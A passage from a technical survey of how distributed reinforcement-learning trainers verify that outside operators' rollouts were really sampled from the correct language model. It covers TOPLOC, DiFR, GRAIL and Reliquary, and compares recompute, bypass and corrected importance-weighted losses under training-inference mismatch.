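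All the results are the company's own claims. For a 3-billion-parameter model, honest owners with two different GPU types had p-values above 0.999. The p-value was about 0.150 for an 8-bit version of the model and about 0.006 for a 1-billion-parameter substitute. The company reports perfect separation in its experiments and says that checking 10 positions took 0.98 seconds.

The limit of 0.95 needs calibration like any other, because it does not correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate. The test assumes two independent samples, but here both sides calculate probabilities for the same tokens. If the record is unaltered, the two sets of values nearly coincide and the p-value is close to 1.

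The method is better at detecting a substituted model than an altered record. If 20 of 4,000 tokens are false, a random sample of 10 positions has only about a 5% chance of including one. Pooling also discards the link between each value and its token, so swapping two log-probabilities would not change the result. A trainer that recomputes the whole trajectory avoids both limitations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested a simpler check that uses only the average recomputed log-probability of the tokens. They defeated it by lowering a 4-bit model's sampling temperature until its average matched the correct model's, and detection fell almost to chance. Comparing each token's recorded and recomputed values makes this attack harder, because the provider must also report probabilities that agree with the correct model's.

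But a provider can obtain those probabilities by running the correct model over text from another source. The recorded and recomputed values would agree within the range expected from an honest provider, even though the correct model sampled none of the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that scoring finished text often has three to five times the throughput of generating it.

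## Checking that the recorded tokens were sampled from the model

Comparing log-probabilities tests whether a text's recorded values match what the correct model computes for it, but not whether that model sampled the text. Karvonen and colleagues call the first property reconstructability and the second generation authenticity.

The source matters because the policy gradient assumes that the model in training chose the tokens. Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, work out what happens when it did not. They run Reliquary, a network that pays independent operators for rollouts. Let $p$ be the trainer's distribution at one position and $q$ the distribution that the token really came from. The expected gradient is

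$$\mathbb{E}_q[A\,\nabla \log p(a)] = \mathbb{E}_q[A]\sum_v q(v)\,\nabla \log p(v) + \text{Cov}_q\big(A,\ \nabla \log p(a)\big).$$

The covariance is the learning signal, which favors tokens that lead to better outcomes. The other term is zero if $q = p$, but otherwise it trains the model to imitate the source of the text, as supervised fine-tuning would. Suppose the correct model in the calculator example gives "391" a probability of 0.60 and the real source gives it 0.90. With a constant advantage of +1, the update raises the token's logit in proportion to the 0.30 difference, even if "391" is no better than the alternatives. Recomputing the old policy does not remove this effect, because the PPO ratio still starts at 1.

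### When the sampler needs checking

A team that runs its own rollout engine has little need for this check. If the engine signs its tokens as it samples them, the signature shows that they came from a trusted program. The remaining risk is a bug in the sampler, which a signature can't detect. Karvonen and colleagues cite a fault that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being sampled, and the model sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters. Testing the sampler occasionally would probably have caught the fault sooner.

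Checking that the recorded tokens were sampled from the model is much more important when outside machines generate the rollouts. Operators who are paid per token can save money by running a cheaper model, and sampling takes most of the computation. Fanucci and El Hassani put sampling at about 4.5 times the training computation in INTELLECT-2.

A cryptographic proof could in principle show that a particular computation produced the output. But Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) estimated in *TOPLOC* that one such system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to generate the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and another 18 days to check it. Practical methods therefore repeat the model's computation and allow for rounding. They compare either the model's internal activations or the tokens it should have drawn from known random numbers.

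### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the largest activations

TOPLOC records a fingerprint of the model's final hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this list has 4,096 entries per token. The method has four steps:

1. After every 32 new tokens, the rollout engine takes the final-layer activations and finds the 128 largest.
2. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial and stores the coefficients.
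3. The verifier runs the same model over the finished text in one parallel pass and finds its own 128 largest activations.
4. It evaluates the stored polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own values.

The largest activations are the most reproducible, because rounding affects small numbers more. Ong and colleagues compared the activations for the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers. The exponent was the same in both computations for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

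The polynomial saves space. Suppose the three largest activations were at positions 1, 2 and 4, with values 4, 9 and 3. In arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts, exactly one polynomial of degree two or less passes through these points:

$$P(x) = x^2 + 2x + 1.$$

It gives $P(1) = 4$, $P(2) = 9$ and $P(4) = 25 \equiv 3$. The engine stores three coefficients instead of three positions and three values. A fingerprint of 128 points takes 258 bytes, with 2 bytes for each coefficient and 2 for the modulus that shortens the positions. This is about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 for storing every final-layer activation. The fingerprints would add about 400 KB to the 50,000-token record from the hashing section, nearly doubling its size.

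The verifier counts how many of the 128 exponents differ. Where they match, it also compares the remaining digits. For BF16, Ong and colleagues reject a fingerprint if more than 38 exponents differ or if the average difference in the digits is too large:

| Comparison | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different GPUs or number of GPUs | at most 20 |
| Same model, different attention software | at most 28 |
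| Limit for rejection | more than 38 |
| Same model with an altered system prompt | at least 67 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

The method classified every case in these tests correctly, but smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues report only a small margin between 8-bit and BF16 inference, and Karvonen and colleagues found that using a single limit for all models missed quantization, the use of lower-precision numbers. The problem was the limit rather than the fingerprint, because a simple classifier they trained on TOPLOC's measurements for each model detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from a few tokens.

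They also propose a smaller fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. Both sides multiply the activation vector $a$ by the same random matrix $P$, which reduces thousands of numbers to between 1 and 64, and the verifier measures the distance between the results:

$$d = \lVert P a - P \hat{a} \rVert_2.$$

In most tests, it needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy. In the hardest case, a mixture-of-experts model with an 8-bit attention cache running on a different type of GPU from the verifier's, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

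Neither fingerprint tests how the sampler chose the tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues sampled from the correct model with the wrong random seed, Activation-DiFR detected the error no better than chance at false-alarm rates below 1%. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that checking the sampling algorithm is outside TOPLOC's scope.

### DiFR: sampling with a shared random seed

The random numbers used in sampling come from a formula that starts from a seed. If the verifier sets the seed, it can work out which token the rollout engine should have drawn. Token-DiFR (Karvonen et al.), whose calibration the previous section described, relies on this.

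Most inference engines, including vLLM, sample with the Gumbel-max trick. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the engine draws a uniform random number $U_v$ between 0 and 1, converts it to noise and adds the noise to the token's logit $\ell_v$. It then picks the highest total:

$$G_v = -\log(-\log U_v), \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + G_v).$$

At a temperature of 1, this picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Once the noise is fixed, however, the choice depends only on the logits. The verifier repeats the calculation and measures how far the recorded token $a$ fell short of the winner:

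$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{a}} + G_{\hat{a}}) - (\ell_a + G_a).$$

Suppose the model had three options at position 13 of the calculator example. Log-probabilities can replace logits here because the two differ only by a constant.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Shared noise | Total | Gap $\delta$ if recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 391 | 0.60 | −0.511 | 0.40 | −0.111 | 0 |
| The | 0.30 | −1.204 | 0.90 | −0.304 | 0.19 |
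| 381 | 0.10 | −2.303 | 1.20 | −1.103 | 0.99 |

The engine should have drawn "391". A record containing "381" with a log-probability of −2.303 would pass a comparison of log-probabilities, and a correct sampler would draw that token one time in ten. But with this noise, the sampler could have drawn "381" only if its logits were quite different. If rounding changes each logit by at most 0.04, it can change the choice only when the two highest totals of logit plus noise are within 0.08 of each other, and here they are 0.19 apart.

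In practice, more than 98% of tokens matched between the engine and the verifier. The method needs no fingerprint and adds only the seed to the record, but a matching token gives little evidence of a small fault, so the verifier has to average over many tokens. The table shows results for the mixture-of-experts model, which was the hardest to check. The score summarizes detection at false-alarm rates below 1%. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

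| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit attention cache | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The first row is the most relevant to where tokens came from. The wrong-seed tokens came from the correct model, so their probabilities were normal, but 100 tokens were enough to show that they had not been sampled with the required seed. The detection failure in the last row is partly due to combining honest runs on different GPUs, which widened the normal range. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the engine, it could detect even this fault from a few thousand tokens.

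Given these numbers, a trainer can judge a long trajectory by itself but has to pool short ones by operator. A fixed seed also makes it harder for operators to sample several answers and submit the one they prefer, because each attempt has only one expected draw.

The main drawback is that the operator has to coordinate with the verifier by using a known sampling procedure, accepting a seed for each request and keeping its random numbers matched to the verifier's. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes one way the numbers can stop matching. When filtering leaves only one possible token, some software, such as Ollama, skips the random draw, while the verifier's software may still make it. Every later draw would then use different numbers.

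Fanucci and El Hassani compute the noise for each token from a hash of its position instead of using a running sequence. Their first version counted positions incorrectly whenever vLLM paused a request to free memory, which penalized honest operators with small GPUs. Speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them, also makes checking harder. Karvonen and colleagues propose recording whether each token was accepted, resampled or added at the end, but they have not tested this. Reliquary turns speculative decoding off.

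If an operator cannot share seeds, the verifier can use the average log-probability of the tokens instead. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this method needs about 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect faults such as quantization and is easier to manipulate.

### GRAIL: a small sketch for every token

The Grail network, whose signatures an earlier section described, is named after the protocol it uses. In one-covenant's *grail*, the name stands for "Guaranteed Rollout Authenticity via Inference Ledger". Templar Research's *grail-v0* explains the original design, which uses the largest final-layer activations, as TOPLOC does, but reduces them to a single 4-byte number per token, called a sketch.

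The operator takes the 32 largest activations and assigns each to a numbered bucket from −15 to 15. The buckets are logarithmic, so they cover a wide range of sizes and absorb small rounding differences. It then multiplies each bucket number $b_i$ by a random coefficient $r_i$ between −127 and 127, which the validator also knows, and adds the results:

$$s = \sum_i r_i\, b_i.$$

With three activations in buckets 12, −12 and 7 and coefficients of 50, −20 and 31, the sketch is $600 + 240 + 217 = 1057$. If rounding moves the third activation to bucket 8 on the validator's machine, the validator gets 1088. The difference of 31 is within the original tolerance of 50. That tolerance grew for later tokens because rounding errors accumulate. The validator checks 16 positions per rollout, and a failed sketch leads to a ban of about two hours.

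A pull request merged in April 2026, *feat(release): distributed trainer, full SGLang pipeline migration, 5k unique-rollout cap* (erfanMhi, 2026), changed these settings considerably. In it, erfanMhi explains that Grail had assigned coefficients by ranking the activations by size, so rounding could swap two of nearly equal size. In the example, swapping the first two would change the sketch from 1,057 to −623. The new version orders activations by their position in the layer, which rounding does not affect. It also uses 16 activations instead of 32 and raises the base tolerance from 30 to 6,000.

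The developers set the new tolerance using 545 million token positions from six models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on three types of GPU. The worst passing combination had 27% headroom. They calibrated a separate limit on log-probability differences using 430,650 honest trials across GPUs, batch sizes and attention software, and no trial exceeded it. If the trials were independent and typical of real use, the false-alarm rate is probably below 1 in 140,000.

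These trials measure only false alarms. For missed faults, Grail's developers offer calculations. Templar Research put the chance of guessing 16 sketches at about 1 in $2^{148}$, and erfanMhi gives about 1 in $10^{167}$ for 32 sketches under the new version. Both calculations assume that a guess is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sketch's range. More importantly, they assume that the guesser doesn't have the model, but every operator in the network has a copy of it.

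In early use of Grail, Templar Research found operators submitting text that the correct model had not sampled, even though the sketches were valid. The sketches were not enough because, as Templar Research puts it, the trainer consumes tokens rather than hidden states. It added a check on the probabilities the correct model gives to the submitted tokens. After trying several statistics, it chose the 10th percentile and sometimes the median. This check can flag honest rollouts, so an operator is penalized only if a large share of its sampled rollouts fail.

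A faulty check can also reject honest operators' work. According to erfanMhi, an earlier version of the probability check ignored the temperature and repetition penalty, so rollouts that used non-default settings consistently failed. Another bug occurred when operators left out a group of rollouts: the validator miscalculated which prompts they should have answered and rejected their work.

Grail also trains on rollouts before they have been checked, since its validators examine them about six minutes after operators produce them. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) states that the trainer can take up to eight gradient steps in that time. Templar Research accepts the risk because a dishonest operator could affect only one such period before being banned, and this did not destabilize training in its experiments.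 Using anonymous operators, Miahi and Belilovsky trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on mathematics and one on programming, whose accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points. This shows that such a network can train a model, but not how much the checks contributed.

### INTELLECT-2's combination of checks

INTELLECT-2 (Jaghouar et al., May 2025) was an early test of these ideas in a large training run. It required a TOPLOC fingerprint for every answer. Building the fingerprints slowed sampling by only about 1%, because the CPU built them while the GPU kept generating. Validators could check answers up to 100 times as fast as contributors could produce them.

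Fingerprints do not verify how tokens were sampled, so Jaghouar and colleagues added two tests of the tokens. The first checked how an answer ended. Long answers take more compute to generate, which gives contributors a reason to stop early. An answer therefore had to either reach the maximum length or end with an end-of-sequence token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.

This simple rule also rejects some honest answers. If the end token has a probability of 0.05, an honest sampler will draw it one time in 20. Fanucci and El Hassani found honest answers to instruction-following tasks that ended with a token of probability $6.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Reliquary instead limits the gap $\delta$ for the final token to 1, which allows an unlikely ending if the shared noise accounts for it.

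The second test examined the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. When the correct model generates the text, most tokens have probabilities near 1, and progressively fewer have probabilities closer to 0. When a smaller model generates it, the correct model assigns very low probabilities to many of the tokens, which creates a second peak near 0. Templar Research later tried a standard measure of two-peaked distributions, but found that it and several other statistics were too noisy or too sensitive to the prompt, so it settled on the 10th percentile.

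The remaining checks, described earlier, covered the choice of questions and the range of the rewards. Rewards needed checking because contributors' machines also ran the tests that graded the model's code.

Validators can save work by checking a random selection of submissions and penalizing contributors who fail. If they check 10% of batches, someone who submits 20 false ones will be caught at least once with a probability of

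$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

This may be enough to make cheating unprofitable, but it protects the model less well. On average, 18 of the 20 false batches would go unchecked, and a trainer that uses unchecked batches would train the model on them.

### Seeded sampling in later training runs

Reliquary goes further than INTELLECT-2 by using shared noise for both verification and training. Fanucci and El Hassani compute the token that the trainer's own model would have drawn at each position, which costs one extra comparison of logits in the forward pass that training needs anyway. The share of tokens that match, counted only where the model is less than 99% certain, serves as the check. These are the rates they measured with a 9-billion-parameter model:

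| How the operator sampled | Share of tokens that matched |
|---|---|
| BF16, with the final layer in 32 bits | 0.994 |
| BF16 throughout | 0.986 |
| 8-bit attention cache | 0.985 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.963–0.970 |
| 4-bit weights | about 0.855 |

Reliquary excludes a rollout if fewer than 90% of these tokens match or if any gap exceeds 8. These thresholds exclude rollouts from 4-bit models but allow those from 8-bit models. Operators of 8-bit models lose payment for each token that differs.

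Where the tokens differ, the trainer replaces the operator's token in the loss with its own choice $\hat{a}_t$ and keeps the operator's text as context:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t A \log p_\theta(\hat{a}_t \mid s_t).$$

If the operator follows the protocol, $\hat{a}_t$ is a sample from the trainer's model given that context, so the pull toward the operator's distribution disappears on average. The method does not need probabilities from the operator, but it still uses the original token's advantage. If the operator's model wrote "391" and the trainer would have drawn "The", the trainer credits "The" with a success that followed "391". Fanucci and El Hassani tested this on mathematics problems by generating many continuations from each token. Positions where the tokens differed were no more important to the outcome than comparable positions where they matched.

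In small training runs with a 2-billion-parameter model and a deliberately large mismatch, uncorrected training collapsed after 41 and 44 steps at the higher learning rate, while training with substitution remained stable. With a realistic 8-bit sampler, however, uncorrected training did not collapse in 120 steps and ended with a reward about 0.05 higher than with substitution. Substitution therefore protects against larger or growing mismatches but can reduce reward.

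From October 22 to November 2, 2026, Fanucci and El Hassani trained the 9-billion-parameter model for 158 steps on 15.75 billion tokens from 161 operator accounts. On average, 97.9% of the tokens they counted matched, and the trainer replaced 1.21% of all tokens. Early in the run, the limits stopped a faulty or dishonest operator whose match rate fell as low as 58%. The model improved on all eight benchmarks, and its score on a set of software engineering tasks rose from 17.3% to 43.6%. They did not do a comparison run without substitution.

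Operators can use the noise only if it is public, and Fanucci and El Hassani state that their guarantee does not cover operators who adapt their behavior to it. Revealing the noise one token at a time would give a stronger guarantee but would slow generation. The limits depend on how fast the model changes. When Fanucci and El Hassani simulated rollouts four steps old on programming tasks, the limits rejected none of 384 at the usual learning rate and 4 at a rate 2.5 times as high.

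Cryptographic proofs have also begun to cover sampling. In *Sable* (2026), a proof system for bit-exact inference, the verifier recomputes the seed and the random values and checks the rule for ending an answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) includes the sampling rule in its proof. Proving the noise for every token in the vocabulary would take a lot of computation, so it groups tokens into buckets and draws a bucket first. Unlike match rates and fingerprints, such proofs would not depend on limits set from honest runs.

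### Verification costs and old weights

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, object that TOPLOC's verifier needs the model's weights, a GPU and a full forward pass. Their alternative ties the activations to a short code that a client can check without running the model. For LLaMA2, it adds 0.97% to the operator's time and 0.12% to the verifier's. The objection is strong for a hospital or company that rents a model it could not run itself, but weaker in reinforcement learning, where the trainer has the weights and processes every token anyway. They also note that their code does not establish provenance.

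Telling one weight version from the next is a more serious problem for training. Ong and colleagues expect slight updates to a model to be much harder to detect than a different model. Reinforcement learning updates are very slight. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of parameters keep the same BF16 value from one step to the next. A fingerprint with enough tolerance for different GPUs will therefore probably accept weights that are a few versions old.

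Seeded sampling is somewhat more sensitive. In one test by Fanucci and El Hassani, the match rate fell from 0.987 with current weights to 0.982 after two steps and 0.949 after eight. But the drop after two steps is smaller than the difference between two ways of computing the final layer, so a low rate does not identify the version. A trainer that accepts rollouts from outside machines should treat the version number as unverified and use a training method that tolerates some error in it.

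### Tool output, rewards and the loss mask

TOPLOC, DiFR and GRAIL check whether the model's computation fits the context, but they do not check the context itself, so they cannot detect false tool output that the model read. In Reliquary, tool output does not use up any noise positions, because the model did not sample it. To check tool output, a validator would have to run the tool again, which is easy for a calculator but often impossible for a web search, because the results change. When the tool cannot be rerun, the trainer has to rely on signed tool output, as described earlier.

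Rewards also need a separate check. Grail's validators recompute them and confirm that the operator answered the assigned prompt. Recomputing rewards works for mathematics problems and unit tests, where the grader gives the same result every time. It is harder if the grader is another language model or if the reward depends on the state of a machine that no longer exists.

A seeded check can sometimes expose an error in the loss mask, because tool output marked as the model's own will often differ from the tokens the noise would have selected. But predictable tool output can match by chance, and the check can't detect a mask of 0 on a token the model did generate, because the mask doesn't affect sampling. Fingerprints can't detect mask errors either, since the activations are the same whatever the mask. When outside operators run the rollouts, the record of where each token came from should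 therefore come from a gateway that the training team controls.

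## Choosing which probability enters the loss

Once the trainer has accepted a record's tokens, it can have both a recomputed and a recorded probability for each token. The recomputed value comes from the trainer's own forward pass, so editing the recorded log-probabilities can't change it, but it isn't the probability with which the rollout engine sampled the token. The recorded value is that probability if the record is correct, but using it means trusting the rollout engine and everything between the engine and the trainer.

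The choice would not matter if the rollout and training programs agreed bit for bit. In most systems, rounding and expert flips make their probabilities differ, so the choice affects how well the model learns and how much damage a false record can do.

### The three losses

All three options use the clipped PPO term from the first section:

$$\ell(r, A) = \min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

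With $\mu$ for the recorded probability, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the recomputed one and $w_t = \pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$, the losses are

$$L_{\text{recompute}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t m_t\, \ell\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}, A_t\right), \qquad L_{\text{bypass}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t m_t\, \ell\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}, A_t\right),$$

$$L_{\text{correction}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t m_t\, w_t\, \ell\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}, A_t\right).$$

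Recompute-only has the wrong denominator, because it treats the trainer's distribution as the one that produced the tokens. Multiplying by the weight restores the right one:

$$w_t \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}.$$

Suppose the rollout record gives the token at position 6 a probability of 0.50, the trainer recomputes it as 0.48, and training has since raised it to 0.55. The trainer's ratio is 0.55/0.48 ≈ 1.146, and the weight is 0.48/0.50 = 0.96. Their product is 0.55/0.50 = 1.10.

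Bypass and mismatch correction therefore scale an unclipped token's gradient by the same amount, but they measure the clip range from different probabilities. If a token's recorded probability is 0.30 and the trainer computes 0.40, the bypass ratio is already 1.33 before any update, so clipping stops a reward from reinforcing that token at the first step. Mismatch correction measures the clip range from 0.40, so the trainer's ratio starts at 1 and the reward still reinforces the token, with a weight of 1.33.

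Li classifies recompute-only as an incorrect use of PPO and the other two as mathematically correct. He also warns against adding $w_t$ to the bypass loss, because the ratio in that loss already contains $\mu$ and adding $w_t$ would apply the correction twice.

### Training with no mismatch

The harm from the mismatch is hard to measure in an ordinary run, because a bad learning rate or a flawed reward can also cause a collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) removes the mismatch and compares the results. It introduces VeXact, a rollout engine built on verl whose log-probabilities match an FSDP trainer's bit for bit. The engine and the trainer run the same Hugging Face model code and the same batch-invariant kernels, and the attention kernel never splits a long context into parts whose results must be summed later.

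The first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so there was no clipping to hide the effect. The larger model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which trained on mathematics problems with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM it improved until about step 280 and then declined:

| Rollout engine | Training reward | Reward on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition |
|---|---|---|
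| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact, final | 0.753 | 0.534 |

A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact. The rollout engine was the only difference between the runs, so this is good evidence that numerical mismatch alone can ruin training.

The dense model then trained with GRPO and four updates per batch:

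| Rollout engine and old policy | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM, recompute-only | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to near zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, bypass | Fell to about 0.4 without collapsing to zero |

VeXact was again more stable with two other random seeds, another dataset and a small Llama model.

### Why recompute-only and bypass failed

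Recompute-only leaves the pull toward the sampler that Fanucci and El Hassani's formula describes. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call it drift. Suppose the trainer gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while the rollout engine samples them with probabilities of 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08. With a constant advantage of +1, the drift on their logits is

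$$\mu - \pi_{\text{old}} = (0.10,\ -0.08,\ -0.02).$$

GRPO's group comparison does not prevent drift, because the advantages average to zero only across the group as a whole. The expected advantage is still positive after a promising first half of an answer and negative after a mistake.

After each update, the rollout engine receives the trainer's new weights and adds its own error again, so the trainer's target moves with it. This explains how a difference of a few percent per token can build up into a collapse over hundreds of steps. If the rollout engine stayed fixed, the trainer would eventually match it and the drift would be harmless.

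The usual monitoring gave no early warning in the recompute-only run. For the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling, two estimates of the KL divergence between the current and old policies stayed close to those of the VeXact run. Both policies came from the trainer, so their ratio could not reveal a disagreement with vLLM. The disagreement did appear in a more detailed measure from the VeXact study, $-(r_t-1)A_t$, which is each unclipped token's contribution to the loss relative to a ratio of 1. Its average stayed near zero with vLLM's probability in the denominator, but with the trainer's, the values for rewarded and penalized tokens separated, and those for penalized tokens shifted more. Teams that recompute should therefore track $w_t$ as well as the PPO ratio.

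Bypass has the right denominator, so something else must explain its failure. The study hypothesizes that the optimizer improves probabilities as the trainer calculates them, and that some of these improvements disappear when the weights return to vLLM. It tested this by recomputing the log-probabilities of earlier answers after each update. In the first 10 steps of training on school mathematics, 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

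This cannot be the whole explanation, because mismatch correction also takes its gradients from the trainer, and a version of it nearly matched VeXact. Some of the 17.3% may also be tokens whose probability changed so little that rounding determined the direction. Bypass has a further disadvantage in the loss itself, since the mismatch can push a token outside the clip range before training has changed anything.

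### Which correction came closest

The study tested four corrections on the same GRPO task. Two used the bypass loss but discarded whole answers whose probabilities differed too much. Filtering by $w_t$, which compares the two programs under the old weights, gave higher rewards than filtering by the bypass ratio, which also includes the effect of later weight updates.

The closest match to VeXact came from adding a truncated weight:

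$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{1}\big[S(w) \le 0.001\big]\sum_t m_t \min(w_t, 2)\, \ell\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}, A_t\right).$$

The score $S(w)$ measures disagreement over the whole answer, using either $-\log w_t$ or $w_t - 1 - \log w_t$ for each token. The choice made little difference. The paper's formula sums these values, but a sum could hardly stay below 0.001 over thousands of tokens, so the 0.001 limit probably applies to the average. Li gives 0.001 to 0.01 as the typical range for an average.

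This result shows that a correction can work, but the limits came from earlier papers, and the comparison covers one small model on mathematics. Without an exact engine as a reference, a team cannot easily tell whether its own limits are good.

It is less certain whether recompute-only or bypass works better. *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (Xie, Boluki and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model using GRPO with eight updates per batch. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was 0.861 with recompute-only and 0.718 with bypass, and on a coding benchmark it was 0.384 and 0.041. With 32 updates per batch, the mathematics scores were closer, at 0.824 and 0.786. Strictly on-policy training, with one update per batch, reached 0.879 in mathematics and 0.667 in coding.

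In both sets of experiments, GRPO with several updates per batch did worse than its reference under either option, but the worse option differed between them. Run length may explain part of the difference. Xie and colleagues measured mathematics accuracy after 208 steps, while recompute-only reached zero in the VeXact study only after 1,665. The models, data and number of updates also differed, and Xie and colleagues' two bypass results in mathematics each come from a single run, so neither ranking can safely be generalized.

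### Limiting the weight of each token

With the exact weight, drift disappears at each token, because

$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{\mu(a)}\,\nabla \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a) = \nabla \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a) = 0.$$

A few tokens can have very large weights. Yao and colleagues found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0, and disagreements in the other direction produce these large weights. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu, Zhao and colleagues calculated that exact weights raise the bound on the gradient's variance more than twentyfold.

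In August 2025 Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling for this problem. It replaces $w_t$ with $\min(w_t, C)$, where $C$ is commonly 2. They tested it on a 32-billion-parameter model, and within three weeks several training libraries, including verl and OpenRLHF, had adopted it. The abstract of their workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports stable training even with quantized rollouts.

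Two-sided masking drops a token when its weight falls outside a chosen range and otherwise uses the weight unchanged. IcePop, the best-known version, has a default range of 0.5 to 5.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues object that a fixed limit mostly affects uncertain tokens, whose ratios move further for the same log-odds difference. They cap the log-odds difference instead. If $e^{\varepsilon}$ may not exceed $1+\lambda$, the identity turns this into a cap on the weight:

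$$\min\big(w_t,\ 1+\lambda(1-p_t)\big),$$

where $p_t$ is the recomputed probability. With their default of $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is 3.25 for a token with a probability of 0.02, 2.15 at 0.50 and 1.12 at 0.95. Without the minimum of 0.005 for $1-p_t$ mentioned earlier, the cap acted on rounding errors, and average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 29.02%.

They compared the methods on three mixture-of-experts models trained on school mathematics. These are average accuracies on five benchmarks, in percent, over three runs:

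| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact weight | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Truncation at 2 | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Two-sided masking | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| Truncated sequence weight | 32.28 | 35.95 | 68.99 |
| Calibrated cap | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

The calibrated cap performed best each time, but it led two-sided masking by less than one percentage point, and individual runs often varied by about half a point. A badly chosen limit did far more harm. A fixed cap of 1.13 reduced the first model's average to 8.88%, even though it truncated about as many tokens as the calibrated cap.

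The ranking of these methods can also change with the size of the mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin trained the 30-billion-parameter model with a sampler that stored its attention cache in 4 bits. Two-sided masking collapsed late in training, while truncation stayed stable. This may be because masking discards more tokens as the sampler's and trainer's probabilities diverge.

### Rejecting whole answers

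Token weights correct each token's probability given the text before it, but the rollout engine also produces that earlier text with the wrong probability. Multiplying the weights of all tokens corrects this too. Li and Liu (2025) show that the resulting estimate is unbiased but that its variance can grow exponentially with length. If each token's weight has a standard deviation of 0.04, the average squared weight of an answer is

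$$(1 + 0.04^2)^T,$$

assuming the tokens are independent. This is about 5 for 1,000 tokens and about 9 million for 10,000.

Sequence rejection avoids these products by discarding an answer if the two programs' probabilities for it differ too much. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, reject an answer if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a limit. They still divide by the full batch size, so a rejected answer counts as zero and the others do not gain weight.

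They argue that masking one bad token leaves the later tokens in a context that the trainer's model would rarely have produced, and they derive limits on the resulting error. For a 4,096-token answer with a small mismatch, the classical limit is 1,677 and theirs is 4.1. Their limit is much tighter, but it still cannot guarantee an improvement because the maximum reward in the example is 1. The case for rejection therefore depends mainly on experiments.

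In those experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained stably with a limit of either 0.05 on the largest divergence or 0.001 on the average. Training failed when either limit was doubled, but using both doubled limits together worked. The limit on the largest divergence caught isolated outliers, while the limit on the average caught small differences spread over the answer.

Computing exact KL divergences requires the rollout engine's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Marek and Ryabinin calculate that storing these for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens would take 20 TB. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore also give estimates that use only the sampled tokens: $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log w_t)^2$ for the maximum divergence and $w_t - 1 - \log w_t$ for the average.

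Rejection can penalize long answers. A limit on the largest per-token ratio does this because a long answer has more tokens that could exceed it (see the section on altered records). A limit on the product of the ratios penalizes long answers much more. In Li's example, the ratio is 1.1 at every token, so the product is 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,780 after 100. The trainer keeps the short answer and rejects the long one, although both match equally well at each token. The model would then learn mainly from short answers.

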